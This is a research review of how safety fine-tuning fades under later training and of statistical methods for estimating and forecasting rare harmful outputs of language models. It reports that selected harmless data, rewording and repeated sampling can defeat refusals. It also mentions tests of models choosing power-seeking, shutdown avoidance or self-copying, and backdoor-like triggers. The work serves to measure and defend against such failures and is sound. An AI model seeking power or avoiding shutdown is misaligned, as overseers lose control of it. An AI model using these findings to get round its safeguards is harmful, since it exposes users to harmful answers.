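| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 means that the model typically gave each token of the stock refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for the natural answers. The stock refusal therefore produced gradients about as large as those from arbitrary text. In a separate experiment, models learned to repeat a stock refusal within about 100 steps, as quickly as they learned to repeat an unrelated sentence. These results show that stock refusals are unfamiliar to the model and easy to learn, but they don't show that the model will forget them. The natural answers were also longer, and the gradient comparison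 doesn't separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

To test forgetting, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, changing only the answers to the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after this further training:

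| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Natural answers, before | Natural answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Natural answers led to lower rates of harmful responses at both stages, but they also lost much of their effect. In Qwen, the rate rose by 30 points with natural answers and 26 with stock refusals, so it ended lower with natural answers only because it was lower to begin with. Only Llama clearly retained more of its safety with natural answers. It also did so after further training on mathematics problems, when its refusal rate fell from 68% to 34% with natural answers and from 61% to 16% with stock refusals.

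A cleaner comparison used DPO on another model and drew every version's preferred answers from the same pool of safe candidates. When the preferred answers were those to which the model already assigned the highest probability, the rate of harmful responses rose from 14.8% to 58.6% after further training. When they were the least probable ones, it rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. Safety training on the more probable answers therefore lasted somewhat better, although its harmful rate was slightly higher at first.

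Later fine-tuning can undo safety training that was almost completely effective. Standard DPO reduced a Mistral model's rate of harmful responses to 0.1%, but fine-tuning on harmless instructions then raised it to 75.4%.

The outliers in this theory are outputs a model is unlikely to produce. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely the original model was to produce the refusals, but they didn't count how often similar text appeared in pretraining. Their results therefore don't show that a heavy tail in the training data causes refusals to fade.

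### What harmless data can teach

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the later training data instead. Chat models refuse some harmless requests because those requests resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer them can weaken its general tendency to refuse, so it may then comply with harmful requests too.

Further training made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests only when two conditions held. The model had to refuse many of the training requests at first, and the training data had to lack any superficial cue that let it learn the new answers without becoming less inclined to refuse elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the requests in a dataset with such a cue and 91% in a dataset without one. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the dataset with the cue, and 69% after training on the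 one without it. The researchers ran each condition once, but the difference is large.

They also trained the model on four datasets with identical answers but differently worded requests. As the share of requests that it initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, its average harmfulness on AdvBench rose from 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Ordinary harmless data did little damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments, with average scores of 1.00 to 1.13 across three models. Zhang and colleagues found steep losses, but under different conditions. They gave base models only 1,000 safety examples and then ten times as many harmless ones, while Wang and colleagues started with released chat models and mostly used 1,000 training examples. Safety training probably wears off more easily when the model has had little of it.

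The two explanations are compatible, but neither covers every result. Models rarely refuse mathematics problems, so Wang and colleagues' theory does not easily explain why training on these problems weakened refusals. The outlier theory does not explain why two harmless datasets had such different effects on the same model.

Other work suggests that a small part of a harmless dataset can cause most of the damage to a model's safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised the success rate of harmful requests above 70%, compared with only 13% for 100 random examples. Toxicity filters have difficulty detecting such examples. A selection from that earlier experiment did much less harm to Wang and colleagues' newer models, so the danger may depend heavily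 on the model.

### Which safety examples to mix in

A common remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples work best when developers can add only a few. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4:

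| Safety examples added | Random choice | Spread evenly over kinds of harm | Spread evenly, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference by 1,000. We would expect this if a small random sample misses some kinds of harm and a larger one includes nearly all of them. The test had only 14 broad kinds of harm, so the result does not show that 1,000 examples would cover a long tail of unusual situations.

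The success of refusals here does not contradict the outlier theory, because Pham and colleagues used refusals that a language model had written for particular requests instead of one stock phrase. They also did not test whether the effect survived another round of fine-tuning.

The effect of safety data also depends on the model's existing weaknesses. *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing in random safety data gave very inconsistent results. Models learned more from prompts that exposed their weaknesses than from prompts they already refused, which mostly reinforced what they could already do. *SPARD* (2026) found that safety examples work better when they resemble the new task. But when they were almost identical to it, the success rate of harmful requests rose again, to 16.6%, possibly because the examples were too narrow in range.

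Adding more safety data can make a model less helpful. Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 80%, their models kept more of their safety through later training but became worse at following ordinary instructions.

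## How can the probability of a very rare harmful output be measured?

The simplest way to measure how often a model gives harmful answers is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. Even a count of zero gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in m independent samples is (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/m.

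Ten thousand answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To conclude that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million answers without a failure. Even a one-in-a-million rate matters for a popular system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with this rate would occur about 2,500 times a day.

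Measuring a failure rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. The typical error in a count of failures is about the square root of that count, so an estimate accurate to about 10% requires around 100 failures. If the model fails once in a million answers, collecting that many failures requires sampling about 100 million answers.

### What repeated sampling reveals

Most safety tests collect only one or a few answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful output this misses. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each query, they compared one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.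 A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many queries that looked safe, the elicitation probability was small but not zero. With few samples per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per query, it gave harmful answers to more.

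In the last column, a query with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a query with thousands, so the column does not measure how likely the harmful answers were. Some of these answers were also less dangerous than others. One that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then described the steps in general terms.

### Importance sampling

To estimate the probability for each query with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They took answers from a version of the model that was more prone to the harmful behaviour, called the proposal, and corrected for the difference between the two. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

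(1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) × p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight.

The proposal produces a harmful answer x with probability q(x), and the answer adds p(x)/q(x) to the total, so its average contribution is p(x). Adding up these average contributions over all harmful answers gives the original model's probability of harm. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, provided the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

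An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. Suppose the original model has only two possible harmful answers to a query: A, with a probability of 2 in a million, and B, with 8 in a million. The true total is 10 in a million. The table compares two proposals that both give a harmful answer half the time:

| Proposal | Chance of A | Chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Typical error with 100 samples |
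|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 10% | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 1 in a million |
| Poorly matched | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.000004 | 0.008 | 25 in a million |

With the well-matched proposal, about 50 of 100 samples are harmful and each has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is close to 10 in a million. Plain sampling would need ten million answers for the same accuracy. With the poorly matched proposal, B doesn't appear in 90% of runs, and the estimate in those runs is about 2 in a million. If B appears once, the estimate is about 82 in a million.

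The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is

(1/k) × [sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all harmful answers − P²]

where P is the true probability of harm. The sum becomes large if the original model is much more likely than the proposal to give some harmful answer. This problem is hard to detect from the samples. In the 90% of runs without B, the tester sees about 50 harmful answers with identical weights and has no sign that the main one is missing.

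Long answers make it harder to keep the weights similar. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 17,000.

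Angell and colleagues therefore chose a proposal that made harmful answers more common without departing too far from the original model. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was greater when the fault was rarer. These tests covered only single questions and models that answer without reasoning first.

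The comparison is less informative for the rarest harms, because the reference values came from only 10,000 plain samples per query. A harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in that many samples. One of the importance sampling estimates was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with 10,000 samples.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. They used more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They trained a copy of the model to produce each event more often and used it as the proposal. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is included.

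The estimates were efficient but not precise. For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1 million from 1 in 1 billion, but not from 1 in 10 million.

### Reaching a rare answer in stages

Other methods sample from the original model but focus on partial answers that seem more likely to end in harm. Liu and colleagues have the model write many answers in parallel and pause at set points. At each pause, they use the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each partial answer is to end in harm, and group the answers by that estimate. They then copy some answers and drop others so that each group has about the same number, and reweight the answers so that each group keeps its total probability.

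Suppose 100 partial answers start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look risky. Liu and colleagues' method would continue 50 copies from the risky group, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 answers from the other group, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the risky copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but not biased. The same answers can still give an unbiased estimate if the tester later changes the definition of harm.

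Physicists use similar ideas to study rare events such as unusual molecular movements. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied one of these methods to a very small model trained on children's stories, to measure how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured stories rated harder to read by a readability formula. Doing this at several strengths of bias produced many hard-to-read stories, and reweighting them to correct for the bias gave their probabilities under the original model.

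According to a summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generations were enough to produce stories with properties that would appear about once in a hundred trillion plain samples. But when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their full value, so those estimates are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the extreme stories were not sophisticated text. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula counted as a very long word.

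This method needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches the behaviour of interest. Readability can be scored this way, but whether an agent deleted a database is a yes-or-no question. The method can also get stuck because each step changes only the end of an existing answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

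A tester can also measure a harmful behaviour in settings where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant. The logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend, α, rose. They fitted a line to the blends that gave harmful answers less than half the time, then extended it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

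Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6. If each further increase of 0.1 also divides the rate by ten, the predicted rate for the original model is one in a million. If sampling noise had raised the second measurement to 1.3%, the prediction would be nearly four in a million. Using more blends reduces this error, but the line may not stay straight beyond them.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on prompts for which Qwen 3 4B had given no harmful answers in 100 attempts. It distinguished prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that drew none, as accurately as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. It also did better than importance sampling, but for that comparison Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe variant itself as the proposal and didn't search for a better match as Angell and colleagues had. Their test measured how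 well the method ranked prompts, which it could do well even if its estimated rates were all ten times too high.

### When the prompt is random

All the methods so far hold the prompt fixed and measure how the answer varies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fixed the model's response to each prompt and varied the prompt instead. They defined low probability estimation as estimating the chance that a random input leads to a particular kind of output when this chance is too small to measure by plain sampling.

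The experiments used models with one, two and four layers that always chose their most probable token. Each method had to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model choose a given token, and could run the model only about 65,000 times. The true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, came from over four billion random prompts.

Importance sampling, which here means searching for prompts that produce the token, gave the best results. The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such a prompt. Its more successful form splits the model's internal activity for each prompt into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,000 runs then provide about four billion artificial cases, some of which may produce the token even though none of the real runs did.

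Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding a prompt that produces a given output can be impossible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of each one's probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, hopes that such estimates could help to detect a model that behaves well in training and checks for signs that it has been released. The experiments are far from that goal, since they covered only single-token outputs and used prompts whose tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

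The best method also depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which works towards the rare event in stages within the model's internal activity, usually did better when the two kinds of error cost about the same. When underestimates cost much more, the method that overestimated could win. That suits a check for catastrophic failures, but it would waste effort where false alarms are expensive.

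Methods that use a model's internal activity require access to its weights, which the developers of the strongest models keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's answers. It draws a set of random numbers and turns them into a prompt using a fixed rule based on another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure how often models gave extremely long or repetitive answers.

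RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the most extreme answers. It makes small changes to these to get 900 more prompts, accepting only changes whose answers are at least as extreme as the cutoff, and repeats the process. Each round makes the target about ten times easier to reach, so the final probability is a product of larger ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the final set then reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives

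0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, with 1,900 prompts.

In four comparisons on open models, RARETRAP's average estimates agreed with plain sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check them for much rarer events. The estimates also depend on the prompt distribution. Basing the prompts on a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so the estimates can be used to compare models but don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

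The methods differ in what varies and what access they need:

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | Weights | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer | Weights | Mainly events with a known probability |
| Liu and colleagues | Answer | Internal activity | Toxic stories and other safety tasks |
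| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | Ability to continue partial answers | Hard-to-read text |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answer | Next-token scores of two models | Harmful answers |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Weights | One chosen token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt, and also the answer for the two closed models | Answers only | Overlong or repetitive answers |

### Errors by the judge

Every estimate of harm also depends on whoever or whatever decides which answers are harmful. For large samples this is usually another language model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate and the rate a judge reports:

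reported rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true rate, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it will flag nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 safe ones, so the reported rate is about 100 times too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives that, for rare content, the relative error is roughly the judge's false positive rate divided by the true rate of harmful content. Importance sampling doesn't avoid this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including safe answers flagged by mistake.

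The standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes, solves the equation for the true rate:

θ = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this works only if the tester knows f very precisely. Underestimating f by 1% roughly doubles the corrected rate, and overestimating it by 1% makes the rate negative. Measuring f to within 1% would take about ten million answers already known to be safe. Having people read the 1,009 flagged answers would be far less work, and it would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the harmful answer that the judge missed.

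False positives could also inflate the results of repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries that got only safe answers would appear to have a harmful one after 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues' judge must have had a lower false positive rate than that on Olmo 3, where it flagged an answer for only 17.9% of queries. If it was equally accurate for all five models, false positives can explain at most a quarter of the 74% of queries flagged for Llama 3.1 8B. But the judge may have made more mistakes on models whose refusals include more detail.

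Judges can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of agents that handle transactions for customers and estimated that it caught only 18% to 22% of failures. If such a judge reports a failure rate of 10%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raises. A reported rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people have measured what share of failures the judge misses. If it catches 20% of failures, the 3/m limit becomes 15/m.

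### The effect of rewording

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate would cover only one wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

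Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so Angell and colleagues checked a subset of 100 queries with plain sampling. With 100 answers per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings. The increase is therefore real, although some rewordings also changed the request slightly. For example, one removed a customer's admission that they wanted to trick a shop into giving a refund.

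If the other 24 rewordings of the xenophobia question were as safe as the original, the average risk over all 25 would still be about 1.1%, almost entirely because of one wording. Testing only the original would underestimate that average by a factor of about 86,000. Forecasting risk across many users therefore also requires estimates for many different queries.

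## Can a small test forecast failures across billions of queries?

A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users will send billions. Even if every test query looks safe, some of the untested ones may regularly produce harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast how dangerous the riskiest of those queries will be.

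Forecasting starts with measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model fails when given that query. This is more informative than a single harmless answer, which shows only that the model did not fail on that attempt. If the probability is 1 in 100 million for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000, it will probably be higher still for the riskiest of 100,000.

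### Extending the tail

A straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon pass 100%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.22 for a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for a probability of 50%. It rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so any forecast score converts back to a valid probability.

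The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family and that their tail follows a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

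where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, they treat the highest score as the level that 1 query in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as the level that 2 in 1,000 reach, and so on. Extending the line gives the score that one query in n reaches:

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. The first two rows below are within the range of the test, and the others are forecasts:

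| Number of queries, n | Score that one query in n reaches | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.94 | 87% |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the logarithm of the probability. The riskiest test query almost never drew a harmful answer, yet the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that draws a harmful answer a tenth of the time. These levels are not upper limits, because the worst of n queries exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*).

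### Three measures of risk

The same fitted tail can answer different questions about a deployment:

| Measure | Meaning | Forecast for 100,000 queries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the queries | About 10% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold | 1 in 10,000 for a threshold of 1% |
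| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one answer | About 44% |

Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can reuse the most effective query. Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query gets a harmful answer, describes ordinary use better. It can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause harm. For example, three million queries that each have a one-in-a-million elicitation probability give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues randomly draw elicitation probabilities from the test results and the fitted tail, then combine them.

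### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main tests, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that a tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, rather than any harmful answer. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts of worst-query risk against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

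They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Here they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measured the probability of the harmful choice.

For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so that typical queries largely determine its forecast of the tail. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten:

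| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous topics, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous topics, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Harmful choices, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Across all the settings for worst-query risk on dangerous topics, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts on dangerous topics were within a factor of ten.

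Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. On dangerous topics, the straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

Many of the probabilities in these tests were too small to matter in practice. A forecast of 10⁻²⁰ for a true value of 10⁻²² counts as an error of two orders of magnitude, though nobody would ever see the answer in either case. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted how many contained a key word from the harmful instructions. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method had predicted this 75% of the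 time.

Forecasts can also guide the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheaper or a more expensive model should write attack queries on a fixed budget. This method chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

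None of these tests comes close to billions of queries. They extended forecasts by a factor of at most about 1,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require an enormous number of test queries.

### Better estimates and more realistic queries

Using one fixed sentence is a weakness, because a model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful questions, used 30% as a test set, and forecast the worst-query risk for the rest:

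P(worst of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − (share of queries at or below τ)ⁿ

where τ is a chosen elicitation probability. If 1% of test queries exceed τ, a set of 300 new queries has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. The forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%.

This was an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues tackled. The second set was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of almost every question in both. Angell and colleagues took the share of queries below τ directly from the test results instead of fitting a tail, so they cannot predict a risk higher than any they have already measured.

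Researchers at OpenAI test new models on real conversations instead of invented queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method. They take conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and estimate how often each kind will occur. After release, they can compare the estimates with the actual rates.

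This makes the test much more like real use, but it still relies on counting failures. A failure that occurs once in a million replies has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 100,000 conversations. The users in the old conversations were also responding to an older model, and they may ask a new one for different things. A developer could combine the two approaches by measuring the elicitation probability for each real conversation and extrapolating the tail from those probabilities. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest building test sets from past use or small trial releases.

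### When the forecast goes wrong

The forecast depends entirely on ten scores. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the usual best estimate of its slope from ten scores is typically off by about a third. In the worked example, misestimating how fast the score rises by that much would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 10% to about 3% or 23%.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method also tends to overestimate risk, partly because it fits rank to score and then inverts the line, so scatter among the ten points makes the forecast climb too fast. If the tail in the example were exactly straight, the forecast score for 100,000 queries would average −0.20 instead of −0.83, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 29% instead of 10%.

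A rare but dangerous kind of query can reverse this bias. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests, as a backdoor trigger would. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the phrase, but 100,000 queries will contain it about ten times. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them will not predict the sudden change in behaviour.

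The tail may not be straight either. Schwarzer and Niekum scored real conversations from the public WildChat dataset in five ways, including the length of the reply, its toxicity and the probability of it beginning with an offensive word. They then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On average, the forecast was too high for four of the scores and too low for the fifth. For some scores, this was probably because the score had an upper limit and the fitted line did not. A method that works for one behaviour may therefore need correction for another.

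Attackers violate the method's assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They learn from each attempt to defeat a model's safeguards, so their later queries will be more dangerous than a random sample. They can also repeat a query that sometimes works. In the example, an attacker who sent the query with a 10% elicitation probability 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

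Ordinary users may also change what they ask as they find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast. This could reveal a gradual rise in risk, but might not catch a sudden rise before the first failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make failures easier to forecast by changing the model. They told a model with 600 million parameters to keep a one-word password secret, then trained it with a penalty for errors in the straight-line forecast. An early version of this penalty often made models more predictable by making them less safe, so the researchers blocked updates that would increase the risk on individual prompts.

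The new method reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold on new passwords. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced the error less than 20-fold, although it prevented leaks about equally well. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the new method reduced the error only by a factor of 1.4. The training prompts included the same rare type of attack as the test prompts, so the experiment does not show that the method works for unanticipated attacks.

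### Do failure tails come from data tails?

In the worked example, about 99% of the aggregate risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries. This may be because the training data contain few examples of the situations in those queries, so the model never learned to handle them safely. A straight-line tail fits the data well, but many unrelated processes can produce such a tail, so the fit does not favour this explanation over others.

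Elicitation probabilities can also differ greatly between queries because small differences in the probability of each token compound over an answer. A harmful 20-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in a million if each token has a probability of 50%, and about 1 in 27,000 if each has 60%. Modest differences between queries could therefore produce a wide range of risks even if the training data covered every situation equally.

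Repeated sampling also produces power laws, though these may not come from the training data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains a pattern that earlier researchers found when models made many attempts at mathematics problems and when attackers made many attempts to get harmful answers. Once the number of attempts, k, was large, the share of problems or prompts without a single success fell roughly as a power of k.

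This is surprising because the chance that one query fails on all k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The average over many queries can fall more slowly because queries with the smallest p take the longest to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average falls as k^−b if the density of queries near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove that the converse holds under mild conditions.

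An even spread of elicitation probabilities between 0 and 1 is enough to produce a power law. The average share of queries that have not succeeded after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every query instead had a probability of 50%, only about one in 1,000 would remain after ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found distributions of roughly the required shape for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers succeeded with every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. With no group of highly resistant prompts to slow the decline, the share of prompts without a success fell faster than a power law.

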